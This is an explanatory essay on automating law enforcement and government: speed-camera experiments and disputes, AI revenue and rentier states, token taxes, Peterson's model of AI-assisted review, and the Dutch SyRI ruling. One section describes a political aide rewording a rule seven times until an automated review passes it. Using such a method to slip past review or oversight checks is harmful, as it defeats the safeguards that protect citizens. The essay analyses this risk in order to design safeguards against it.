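A speed limit looks like the simplest rule to automate, since a car is either above it or not. Hartzog, Lisa Shay and two colleagues tested this by asking 52 programmers to write software that would enforce one. The programmers worked separately, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes them as third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, who had two weeks for the job.

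The groups all worked from speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a matching set of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand, but their instructions differed. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that programs written by the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, while those written by the intent-of-the-law group issued one. These figures are presumably averages, since the programmers worked alone. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than ten miles an hour. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. Police stationed at most two cars along the same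 commute on any given day, and often none.

Much of the spread came from how programmers counted offences. A traffic officer doesn't face this problem because a radar gun gives one reading, but the Prius produced a continuous stream of them. Programmers had to decide whether a minute of speeding was one offence or dozens, and whether an offence ended when the car briefly dropped below the limit. The statute didn't specify this because its drafters had never imagined such data. Programmers also had to choose a tolerance. On hilly stretches the car exceeded the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a program without any tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

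The experiment was small and artificial. Students wrote the code for one drive, and in a real department somebody would notice 498 tickets going to one commuter. An agency could also remove most of the variation by writing down its tolerance and its definition of an offence. But that document would matter more to drivers than the posted speed limit, and in most places no legislator votes on it. According to Robohub, the researchers concluded that somebody with the authority to make rules should make these decisions, and that the code should be open to examination.

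When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own software, almost all said no. One said she would, if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

### Keeping enforcement inefficient

Hartzog and colleagues went on to propose a principle for automating enforcement, which they divide into surveillance, analysis and action. With a red-light camera, surveillance is taking the photograph, analysis is matching the number plate to an owner, and action is posting the ticket. They argue that if a government automates one of these, it should deliberately preserve slowness and human judgement in the others. Otherwise each automated step creates pressure to automate the next, because cheap cameras record more violations than clerks can process, and leaving processed violations unpunished looks like indifference to the law.

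In Modesto, California, a veteran police officer, Steve Silva, checked each case that the camera supplier sent him, usually about 40 cars a morning. He rejected around 20 per cent, sometimes because the photograph was poor or a large vehicle hid the line on the road. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer was at the scene, saw the event and issued the ticket in person, which removed most of the reason for having cameras.

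Silva's review took a few hours a day. A system that flagged 4,000 cars would need a hundred officers like him, or fewer officers who looked less carefully. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing research that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. Their principle of preserving inefficiency in proportion to automation also lacks a unit of measurement, so nobody can say how many officers' hours would balance a new camera. They accept that the theory needs refining for specific cases.

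When Silva dismisses a case, the driver benefits, but the legislature gets no feedback on the law. Drivers used to learn how police used their discretion by seeing which speeds officers let pass. The public can't see back-office reviews unless the department publishes how many cases it rejects at each junction, and why. If officers reject half the tickets at a junction, the stop line may be badly placed, or the officers may consider the rule silly.

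Citizens can restore some inefficiency to enforcement themselves. Hartzog and colleagues discuss masks, number-plate films and other countermeasures, and think people find it more acceptable to resist a machine than a police officer. They mention German activists who made a game of destroying surveillance cameras, with points for each camera and a bonus for creativity. Resistance on a much larger scale soon followed in France.

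### Speed cameras in France and Ontario

Speed cameras are a demanding test of this argument because they probably save lives. Speeding contributed to crashes that killed 11,258 people in the United States in 2020, according to the *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide*, an American manual for local authorities. A 2010 Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues covered 35 studies and found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by between 11 and 44 per cent near cameras. The studies were of moderate quality at best, according to the review. Authorities often install cameras after an unusually bad year, when crashes would have fallen anyway, so the weaker studies probably overstate the effect, but the studies consistently found a reduction. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, considers cameras potentially very effective as a supplement to police patrols, not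 a replacement.

In July 2018 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, lowered the speed limit on two-way roads without a central barrier from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour by decree, without a vote in parliament. Many rural residents, who depend on these roads, saw it as a rule made by people in Paris who did not share their commutes. The yellow vest movement began that November, prompted mainly by a fuel tax, and attacks on speed cameras multiplied. By January 2019 about 60 per cent of the cameras had been damaged or destroyed, according to the interior minister.

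A law passed that December let France's *départements*, the tier of local government below the regions, restore the 90 km/h limit on roads they manage, and dozens did so on at least some of those roads. The government meanwhile repaired and replaced the cameras. An official evaluation by Cerema, a state research centre, estimated that roads where the limit had been lowered had over 300 fewer deaths in the first year and a half after the change than their earlier average implied. Because so many cameras were out of action in that period, it is hard to tell how many more deaths a fully enforced limit would have prevented.

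Ontario municipalities had used speed cameras, mostly near schools, since about 2020, under rules that Premier Doug Ford's own government had put in place. In September 2025 Ford called the cameras a cash grab and promised to abolish them, and the ban took effect on 14 November. Vandals opposed to the cameras had already cut down one on Parkside Drive in Toronto repeatedly. Yet that summer researchers at the city's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University had reported that cameras reduced the share of drivers speeding in school zones by 45 per cent.

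France therefore changed the speed limit in many places but kept its speed cameras, while Ontario removed its cameras and left the limits alone. If drivers were objecting to a limit that was too low, France came closer to addressing their complaint. In Ontario, a driver who thinks 30 km/h is too slow for a wide avenue still breaks the law by driving at 45, but is less likely to be fined.

Both cases count against the idea that automated enforcement is hard to reverse. Ontario switched its cameras off within two months of the announcement. American towns have done the same by direct vote. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to put red-light cameras on the ballot, and 59 per cent of voters supported a ban. But cameras are an easy target because they stand in plain sight, the fine arrives in the post with a photograph, and voters of all incomes drive. A welfare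 office that automatically matches bank records has none of these features, and people who received false debts from Australia's Robodebt scheme could not physically attack the software.

It is less clear what governments learned from these disputes. The yellow vests had many grievances, and officials couldn't tell from a burned camera which one was behind it. In Ontario, the motorists' association CAA had found that most drivers supported the cameras, so the loudest opponents may have been a minority. CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention* notes that American support also varies by place and is higher around schools. Some drivers may accept the limit itself but object to being a source of revenue. Philadelphia collected $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013, and ACLU's *Extreme Traffic Enforcement* argues that using speed traps to raise money undercuts the legitimacy of safety efforts.

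### Whose disobedience counts

Noncompliance is a biased measure of public opinion because the people who can break a rule are mainly those who are unlikely to be caught or can easily bear the penalty. A surgeon can pay a speeding fine without noticing, while a delivery driver may lose her licence and then her job. Noncompliance also shows only the views of people who want to do what a rule forbids. Pedestrians who are frightened by fast traffic can't show that they want a lower speed limit by breaking the current one, so a legislature that paid attention only to noncompliance would overlook them.

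This objection is strongest where breaking a rule hurts someone else and the rule-breakers have other ways to be heard. It is weaker for rules that mostly affect the person breaking them, especially if that person belongs to a group too small or unpopular to win a vote. Zittrain considers the reply that people who dislike a law should campaign for its repeal instead of celebrating how hard it is to enforce. That is reasonable advice for motorists in Ontario, but it is much less useful to people whom no party wants to represent, or in a country where campaigns no longer change much. Noncompliance matters most in these cases because people's other ways of influencing the law have stopped working.

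Lax enforcement also gives police a choice about whom to stop. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, quoted by Hartzog and colleagues, argues that officers' stereotypes make this choice dangerous, and that American police often use a traffic offence as a pretext to look for evidence of something else. Hundreds or thousands of such stops can alienate a community. Joh saw value in automating traffic enforcement because a camera photographs whoever crosses the line. Stanford CIS (2010), from Stanford's internet law centre, lists her among several scholars who favour building rules into the physical environment because they consider it less discriminatory or more effective.

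This argument is persuasive for roads, provided the city spreads its cameras fairly and doesn't cluster them in poor districts. The old system produced its signal partly by punishing some groups for what others did without penalty. But ending biased stops requires only equal treatment, which a city can provide at almost any level of strictness. It could program every camera to ignore drivers less than ten kilometres an hour over the limit, publish that figure and let the council vote on it. That would keep the tolerance that most drivers enjoyed under police patrols and extend it to drivers who never got it.

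One objection is that leniency keeps bad laws in force, because people who can quietly ignore a rule have no reason to fight it. Ulysses S. Grant said in his first inaugural address, in 1869, that he knew no method of getting bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". The 55 mph limit gives him some support, since it lasted nationally for 21 years while drivers ignored it, compared with about five years for Ontario's speed cameras.

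Grant is likely to be right when strict enforcement hits many voters at the same time and they know which rule is responsible. This resembles the Swedish pension cut, which millions of people could see in the same month. In the invented city, 10,000 fines in one week might well end the ban on lodgers before the next election. He is likely to be wrong when the people fined are few, poor, or ashamed to say so in public. In that case, strict enforcement only punishes them more. Even where he is right, voters may get rid of the enforcement but leave the bad law in place, where a later government could use it selectively.

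Grant's method also works only if people can break the law. Hartzog and colleagues cite Gandhi and Martin Luther King among those who broke laws for moral reasons. Such campaigners often wanted to be arrested, because the arrests made the injustice visible. Full detection would not have stopped them and might even have helped them. Software that made a forbidden march impossible, for instance by refusing to sell train tickets to people on a list, would have left no march or arrests for newspapers to photograph.

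A government can learn more from automated detection than from disobedience alone if it studies the data before it punishes anyone. A council could run new speed cameras for three months without issuing fines and publish the speeds. If most drivers on a wide, straight road exceed the limit and crashes are rare, the limit may be too low. The council could judge this from thousands of readings instead of guessing from what patrol officers let pass. Speed limiters built into every car would make this test impossible once they were switched on, because every reading would stay within the limit whatever drivers thought of it.

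## Revenue that no longer depends on citizens' work

Even people who never break a rule have some influence over their government, because it depends largely on taxes from their wages. AI could weaken this source of implicit control without any change in the tax laws.

Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its 2,000 claims handlers with software from an AI firm. The money that paid their salaries becomes profit for the insurer and the AI firm. The treasury loses the workers' income tax and collects company tax from the two businesses instead. If the same thing happens in most industries, a few firms end up funding most of the state. A better-educated population then brings in little extra revenue, so a finance minister can cut universities or childcare and lose little tax revenue. Governments can also more easily take back whatever else they conceded to keep people working and paying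 taxes.

The sequence could stop at any point. AI might create new work, as earlier machines did. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Firms might also record their profits abroad, as large digital firms already do in low-tax countries. The state would then lose wage taxes and gain little revenue to replace them, leaving it poorer but just as dependent on its citizens. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a version in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

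If labour's share did collapse, higher tax rates could not make up the loss. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε reflects how much the taxable labour base shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value), the ceiling is about 46 per cent of GDP when workers receive 60 per cent of income, and about 18 per cent when they receive 20 per cent.

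### Rentier states and the intelligence curse

The fear that a state would neglect its people if its revenue no longer depended on their work comes from research on oil. In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the rents go directly to the government and that only a few people produce them.

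Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, distinguishes three ways oil income could protect a government from pressure by its citizens. The government can tax them lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say, buy support with jobs and subsidies, or use its money to prevent independent groups from forming. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, the discovery of oil made rulers less accountable to the merchants. John Waterbury, however, disputed the link between taxation and representation, arguing that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

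In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolting. Once AI brings in the money, the first reason disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it.

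AI income doesn't fit Beblawi's definition very well, because AI firms receive it before any government does. Oil states have also behaved very differently from one another. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. (Irwin and colleagues' claim that most people in Oman live in abject poverty is hard to square with these figures.)

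Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people in an AI-funded autocracy, where better surveillance could detect a revolt early. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but leave open whether it would be enough.

### The evidence from oil

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He asked whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. Oil lowered the score of a state as reliant on it as Angola or Kuwait by about 1.5 points, while exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. When he added a measure of personal and company taxes, the oil effect shrank by 17 per cent, so low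 taxes may explain part of it. But the influence of taxes faded within two or three years.

Ross notes in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy when he compared each country only with itself over time. This comparison matters because countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways, such as having a long-established monarchy, that also make democracy less likely.

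In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) made that comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*. Using the same data, they confirmed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. But they found a strong one from about 1980, even when they compared each country with itself over time. Countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had democratized much more slowly than countries without such resources.

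They attribute the change to a shift in who collected the profit from oil in developing countries. Foreign companies kept most of it until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and collected the money themselves. If this is right, who collects the income matters more than whether a valuable resource exists. AI profits that stay with companies would make those companies powerful, much as Crouch feared, but the rentier problem would begin when the government could fund itself from those profits.

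The later evidence is good enough to take the mechanism seriously, but it mostly concerns dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, makes the narrower claim that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last. But according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. These studies contain few examples of established democracies whose governments gradually stop listening to citizens.

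### Do taxpayers pay closer attention?

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) describes an experiment on how individual citizens think, which comparisons between countries can't show. It involved 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that has natural resources and lives mainly on transfers from the central government. In the months before a local election, Paler randomly assigned them to different versions of a public awareness campaign. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Separately, some people in each group received figures on the district's actual spending, while the rest got unrelated information.

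Paler then surveyed everyone and invited them to join a postcard campaign, which took a little effort and so was better evidence of their views than a polite survey answer. The people who had "paid" tax were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to turn against the incumbent. They seem to have felt that more of the budget belonged to them. But people in the windfall group who received the spending figures cared just as much about misused money as the taxpayers did.

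The experiment supports rentier theory only in part. Windfalls made people less curious about government, but no more tolerant of waste once they knew about it. If that holds elsewhere, a state funded by AI revenue could replace some of the lost scrutiny by telling people where the money went without waiting for them to ask. A brief exercise in one district can't show how people would behave after twenty years without income tax, but the statistics are fairly solid. Other researchers reproduced seven of eight claims using Paler's data and code, according to *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

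### A budget with 15 per cent from wages

In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages fall from 60 to 15 per cent of the state's revenue, while AI makes the state richer overall. The numbers are invented.

| Yearly revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | €120 billion (60%) | €45 billion (15%) |
| Taxes on spending and property | €60 billion (30%) | €45 billion (15%) |
| Taxes on companies | €20 billion (10%) | €210 billion (70%) |
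| Total | €200 billion | €300 billion |
| Wage tax lost if a tenth of wages disappear | €12 billion (6%) | €4.5 billion (1.5%) |

Before automation, a general strike or a wave of emigration that removed a tenth of wages would have cut the treasury's income by 6 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent afterwards. A training programme that cost €8 billion a year and raised wages by a tenth would then have brought in €12 billion in tax, so even a minister with no interest in workers had a reason to keep it. After automation, the same programme would bring in €4.5 billion, less than it costs.

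The state still depends on its largest taxpayers. If five AI firms each pay a fifth of the company taxes, each contributes €42 billion, almost as much as all the country's workers together. The finance minister would worry more about one of these firms threatening to leave than about most strikes.

Voters might still keep their influence. The treasury has €100 billion more than before and could run the training programme simply because people want it. A minister who cancels it can still lose her seat. Pensioners already have political influence without doing taxable work, as Sweden's softened pension cut showed. But pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire, and it is hard to say how well an electorate would do if most people lived on transfers. Much would depend on whether elections still controlled what the state did. If software that no minister could change already ran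 the benefits office, voters would need leverage other than elections, and the fall in wage taxes would have removed one source of it.

Governments publish the figures needed to watch for this shift. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine suggest comparing a country's revenue with that of oil states. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The share that comes from taxes on wages would be a better measure, since company tax revenue can rise simply because parliament raises the rate.

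### Norway's head start

Norway is the best evidence that a democracy can receive a windfall and stay democratic. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the public has plainly benefited. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, stresses that before the oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, little corruption and a press that examined the government. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

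The rich democracies that might one day rely on AI revenue have institutions much more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. Ross's model also suggests that oil revenue harms democracy less in richer countries. A new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its income per person were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

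A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the forum LessWrong that Norway and Congo, which the essay also discusses, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. A larger problem is that Norwegians kept their jobs. About 70 per cent of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the government still needs teachers, engineers and the taxes they pay. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large extra income, but not that they can survive the loss of tax revenue from citizens' work. Ross's estimates have the same weakness, because the rich countries in his data usually had educated workers with some bargaining power. AI could make a country richer while taking that power away.

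### Would a token tax help?

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of language models as one way for governments to replace lost wage taxes. These models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. AI companies would pay a percentage of that charge to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too.

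The tax would be hard to collect. A supplier could underreport its tokens, especially the reasoning tokens that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, which run the models, to check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that only this last method would work today. A company could avoid all the checks by running a free model on its own computers. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

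The tax might also fail to replace much of the lost income. It would apply only to final consumption, exempting sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment. The insurer that replaced its claims handlers would probably pay no tax on the software that did their work. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because making a model more efficient doesn't reduce the number of tokens it produces. But their proposed tax is a percentage of the price, so revenue would fall whenever competition made tokens cheaper.

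Even a token tax that worked perfectly would address the shortage of money but not the political problem. Irwin and colleagues warn that states which live on taxes from AI will lose interest in their citizens, and they want governments to pass the tax before that happens. Acting early would make the tax easier to pass, but a later government could keep the revenue and cut the services it paid for. In the invented budget, a token tax could supply part of the €210 billion, but wages would still provide only 15 per cent. The treasury would also gain from every additional token sold, so a minister who limited the use of AI in schools would reduce its income. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to obstruct democracy when governments succeeded in collecting the profits, and a token tax would be a way for governments to collect profits from AI.

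Refusing to tax AI would hardly be safer for citizens, who would then depend on a poor state and very rich companies. The design of the tax may matter more. If Paler's results apply, a household that saw the tax on its own AI bill, with a short account of how the government spent the money, would have more reason to watch the government than one whose supplier paid the tax out of sight. Parliament could also set each citizen's share of the revenue in law, so that a government would need a public vote to take the money back.

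## Officials, courts and procedures that successors inherit

A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would still need people to carry out its orders, unless software could do that too. A minister who wanted to cut off housing support in a district that voted against her would depend on every caseworker who handled claims there, perhaps 300 people. Some might refuse, or send the order to a newspaper. Others might delay the files until after the election, or obey but read every doubtful payslip in the applicant's favour.

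If each of the 300 caseworkers had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of exposing the order, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). If five engineers could make the same change in the software, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent. The real difference is probably smaller, because officials influence one another and a government can frighten or replace a whole office at once. But Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that even irregular resistance matters, because it makes abuse depend on the continued cooperation of particular people.

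The same freedom lets a caseworker turn down a family because she dislikes their accent, or move a file to the top of the pile for a bribe. Software can apply one test to everybody and record each result. Most applicants are more likely to face a careless or biased official than to be affected by an order that officials should refuse, so many of them would ordinarily gain from automation. Peterson acknowledges that leaders can also exploit weak or compromised officials. He doesn't estimate how often officials stop an abuse and how often they commit one, so his paper doesn't show which effect is larger.

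Automation also moves discretion to the people who design the system, as it did when programmers each enforced the same speed limit differently. In a benefits office, one designer might decide for every family whether a missing payslip counts as no income.

With fewer officials involved, fewer people can tell outsiders when something goes wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that an administration's capacity may affect whether problems become public without affecting how many occur. A country with few reported AI failures might therefore have good software or an efficient way of handling complaints in private.

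### A review that insiders can learn

Peterson mainly examines what a new government can do with automated procedures that its predecessor built in good faith. Officials can't simply act on a language model's answers, because the answers vary and officials may have to defend them in court. So they add thresholds, standard reasons and logs until every proposed action either passes a review or gets a flag that delays or blocks it. This makes open abuse easier to detect, but it also makes the review predictable, and people inside the government have the most opportunities to learn what passes.

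For example, a new prime minister might want tax inspectors to harass newspapers that criticise him. His aide drafts an inspection rule that names the newspapers, and the automated review system flags it. The system also flags a version aimed at media companies. The seventh version selects firms with many freelancers and some foreign donations, which still covers the same newspapers, and it passes. If human lawyers had reviewed the drafts, the aide would have had to ask them seven times, and one of them would probably have guessed what he was doing.

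Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass review and actions that are flagged the "alignment surface". It matters most for actions whose legality people dispute, because a review can be consistent where the law is not. He describes a government's procedures with three variables. Scale, x, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review. Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardised and repeatable the review is. Safeguards, r, include limits on how many drafts political appointees can try, separation between the people who run the review and those who carry out policies, and fast remedies for people harmed.

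The chance that a hostile successor finds at least one harmful action that passes review, and that lasts long enough to matter, is then:

p = 1 − exp(−(m + h·x·s))

Here m is the paper's baseline term, the vulnerability that exists without any standardised system, and h is its interaction term, which determines how much scale and codification add in combination. Stronger safeguards lower both. The sum in the inner brackets is the expected number of successful attempts, and exp(−sum) is the chance that none succeeds.

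Peterson fits no data, so any numbers are only illustrative. With m = 0.05 and s = 0.6, the formula gives:

| Scale x | Chance p if h = 1 | Chance p if safeguards halve h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 18% |
| 1 | 48% | 30% |

A country that wanted to keep the chance below 25 per cent would have to stop expanding automation near x = 0.40 if h = 1. With the stronger safeguards, it could continue to about x = 0.79. No single expansion would look like a constitutional change, and the government might pass the limit while digitising a routine service such as parking permits.

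The direction of the argument is more credible than any particular percentage. These results depend heavily on the assumption that one success is enough. In an appendix, Peterson considers a ruler who needs several, and if he needs two, the chance at x = 0.5 falls from 30 to about 5 per cent. On the other hand, the formula treats decision points as independent, but agencies that share software may share its weaknesses, so a wording that works in the tax office might also work in the police department.

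### When more rules stop helping

A ruler can also break the law openly and hope that nobody stops him. Codification makes this harder, because clear rules and good records make violations easier to prove. Peterson combines the two dangers by calculating the chance that at least one succeeds. In the table below, scale stays at 0.5, m is 0.05 and h is 1. The chance that open abuse succeeds falls from 50 per cent without codification to about 2 per cent with full codification. All these values are invented.

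| Codification s | Open abuse succeeds | Harmful action passes review | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 22% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 33% | 37% |
| 1 | 2% | 42% | 44% |

At first, codification makes the country much safer. Beyond a level of about 0.42, it prevents so little further open abuse that the harm from making review more predictable outweighs the benefit. Peterson shows that, under his assumptions, the total risk can start rising at most once, and may never do so. Precise rules can also settle disputed questions, which leaves a hostile government less discretion. If they do this quickly enough, the risk does not start rising again.

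In his model, auditability, such as detailed logs that an outside inspector can read, only lowers the risk, while standardisation that lets insiders predict the result raises it. Reforms usually increase both, but a government could log every draft that ministers submit, give the log to an independent auditor, and limit how many drafts ministers can test. Keeping outsiders ignorant would help little, because the danger comes from people who already have access.

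### Why a temporary push may last

Governments often automate under pressure, such as when a recession doubles benefit claims. Peterson argues that capacity can then grow much faster than safeguards, because new safeguards may need legislation and independent staff. Expansion also tends to force standardisation. For example, an agency's system may process 5,000 cases a day, of which 20 per cent are borderline, and the agency may have just enough staff to examine those 1,000. If the caseload doubles and the agency hires no one, staff can examine only 10 per cent of cases, so the software has to settle more of the borderline ones.

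When the pressure ends, a democratic government may undo only part of this. In the example with x = 0.5 and h = 1, a crisis might leave s at 0.8 and the chance of harm at 36 per cent. The government would have to lower s to about 0.47 to get the chance below 25 per cent. It might lower s to 0.6, where the chance is still 30 per cent, and decide that the next round of rebuilding costs too much. This is a mild form of lock-in, in which an arrangement stays because undoing it costs too much, even for a government that wants to.

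Peterson proves only that this can happen if repair costs are high enough. Under his formula, each equal step of repair reduces the risk by slightly more than the one before, although he writes that the political value of further repair falls as the work proceeds. The government must therefore stop because of the costs or because the remaining standardisation is useful. He also treats the scale of the system as fixed after the crisis, which excludes the simplest repair, using the system less. Ontario stopped using its speed cameras altogether, but drivers didn't depend on them as benefit claimants depend on the office that pays them.

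The model assumes an autocratic successor who wants to weaken democratic checks, so it describes a tool for executive aggrandizement more directly than hollowing out. A democracy can be hollowed out, and become hard to repair, without such a ruler. Because of the same predictability, staff at a well-meaning ministry might learn which phrases get a savings plan through review and stop asking whether the plan is fair.

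Researchers could test part of this after a change of government. Peterson predicts that actions that pass review but cause public disputes will be more common where AI review is widespread and insiders get quick feedback from it. The effect should be weaker where AI only gives advice.

### How a Dutch court stopped a system it could not examine

If officials no longer object, people can still go to court. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of data from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office and other bodies. People got points for each warning sign, with more for rarer ones, and those whose score reached a preset level became potential hits. After analysts checked the hits, the minister could issue a risk report marking someone as worth investigating.

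The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but wouldn't disclose the indicators or the model because citizens might adjust their behaviour. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges couldn't tell whether this description was correct, or whether the model linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The risk of such a link was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The judges ruled that the law behind the system was not "transparent and verifiable" enough to justify the intrusion into private life, and declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect.

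A court can act without understanding the software if it makes the government prove that the safeguards are adequate. It also doesn't have to review thousands of files one by one, because a single case can affect a whole program. The Dutch ruling removed the legal basis for every SyRI project at once, and an Australian case ended Robodebt.

Getting the case before a judge was harder. Two writers had joined the lawsuit, but the court dismissed their claims because they couldn't show that SyRI had processed their data, and the law didn't require anyone to tell them. People could ask whether a register contained a risk report about them, but they would have found nothing there if the system had processed their data without producing a report. The court also turned away the national council of benefit recipients because it had no legal personality. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets certain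 organisations sue on behalf of a wider public, and four of them qualified. In a country without such a rule, secrecy might have protected SyRI from any challenge.

The ruling also came late. The law took effect in January 2014, the claimants sued in March 2018, and the court ruled almost two years after that. A government could have used the system for a full four-year term before a court ruled against it. In this case the delay probably did limited harm, since the government had launched only five projects since 2015. Peterson counts fast remedies among his safeguards because slow ones give a harmful action more time to take effect. He also accepts that courts can't speed up indefinitely, because fair hearings and evidence take time.

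Finally, the judges left the legislature plenty of room to legislate. They accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify linking data, and they did not rule out risk profiles in general. In June 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law on data sharing by four partnerships that deal mainly with organised crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands, *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). The government said the law set strict conditions. A month earlier, the coalition behind the SyRI lawsuit had objected in a letter that the partners could exchange suspicions and entire blacklists as well as facts (SyRI coalitie, 2024).

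The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that under the new law, people receive a notice when organisations exchange their data. Such a notice would have helped the two writers who lost their place in the SyRI case because they lacked this information. Politicians still disagree about whether the law's conditions are strict enough, but it at least gives more people a way to bring future cases.

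### A right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The Hague court left open whether a risk report was itself such a decision. An agency might try to avoid the restriction by having software produce a score and an official sign the result.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions, but the court disagreed, as the National Law Review explains. The case concerned private credit, so it doesn't settle how judges would treat a welfare office. By the same reasoning,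 though, an official's signature shouldn't matter much if she nearly always follows the score.

The German court that referred the case still had to decide whether national law allowed an exception, according to the law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023). This limits the ruling considerably, because a parliament that wants automated decisions may be able to authorise them.

A second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but the company could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claims the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court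 or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

In the imagined country where a family loses its housing support, the judge receives an explanation that nobody can test. The Austrian ruling gives people in the EU a good legal argument against that outcome, because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". A plausible story written afterwards doesn't meet this standard, but somebody with access to the system would still have to check whether the explanation was true. Telling people what would have changed their result also makes the system easier to predict, but one applicant learning about her own case is much less dangerous than a minister's aide who can test a thousand drafts.

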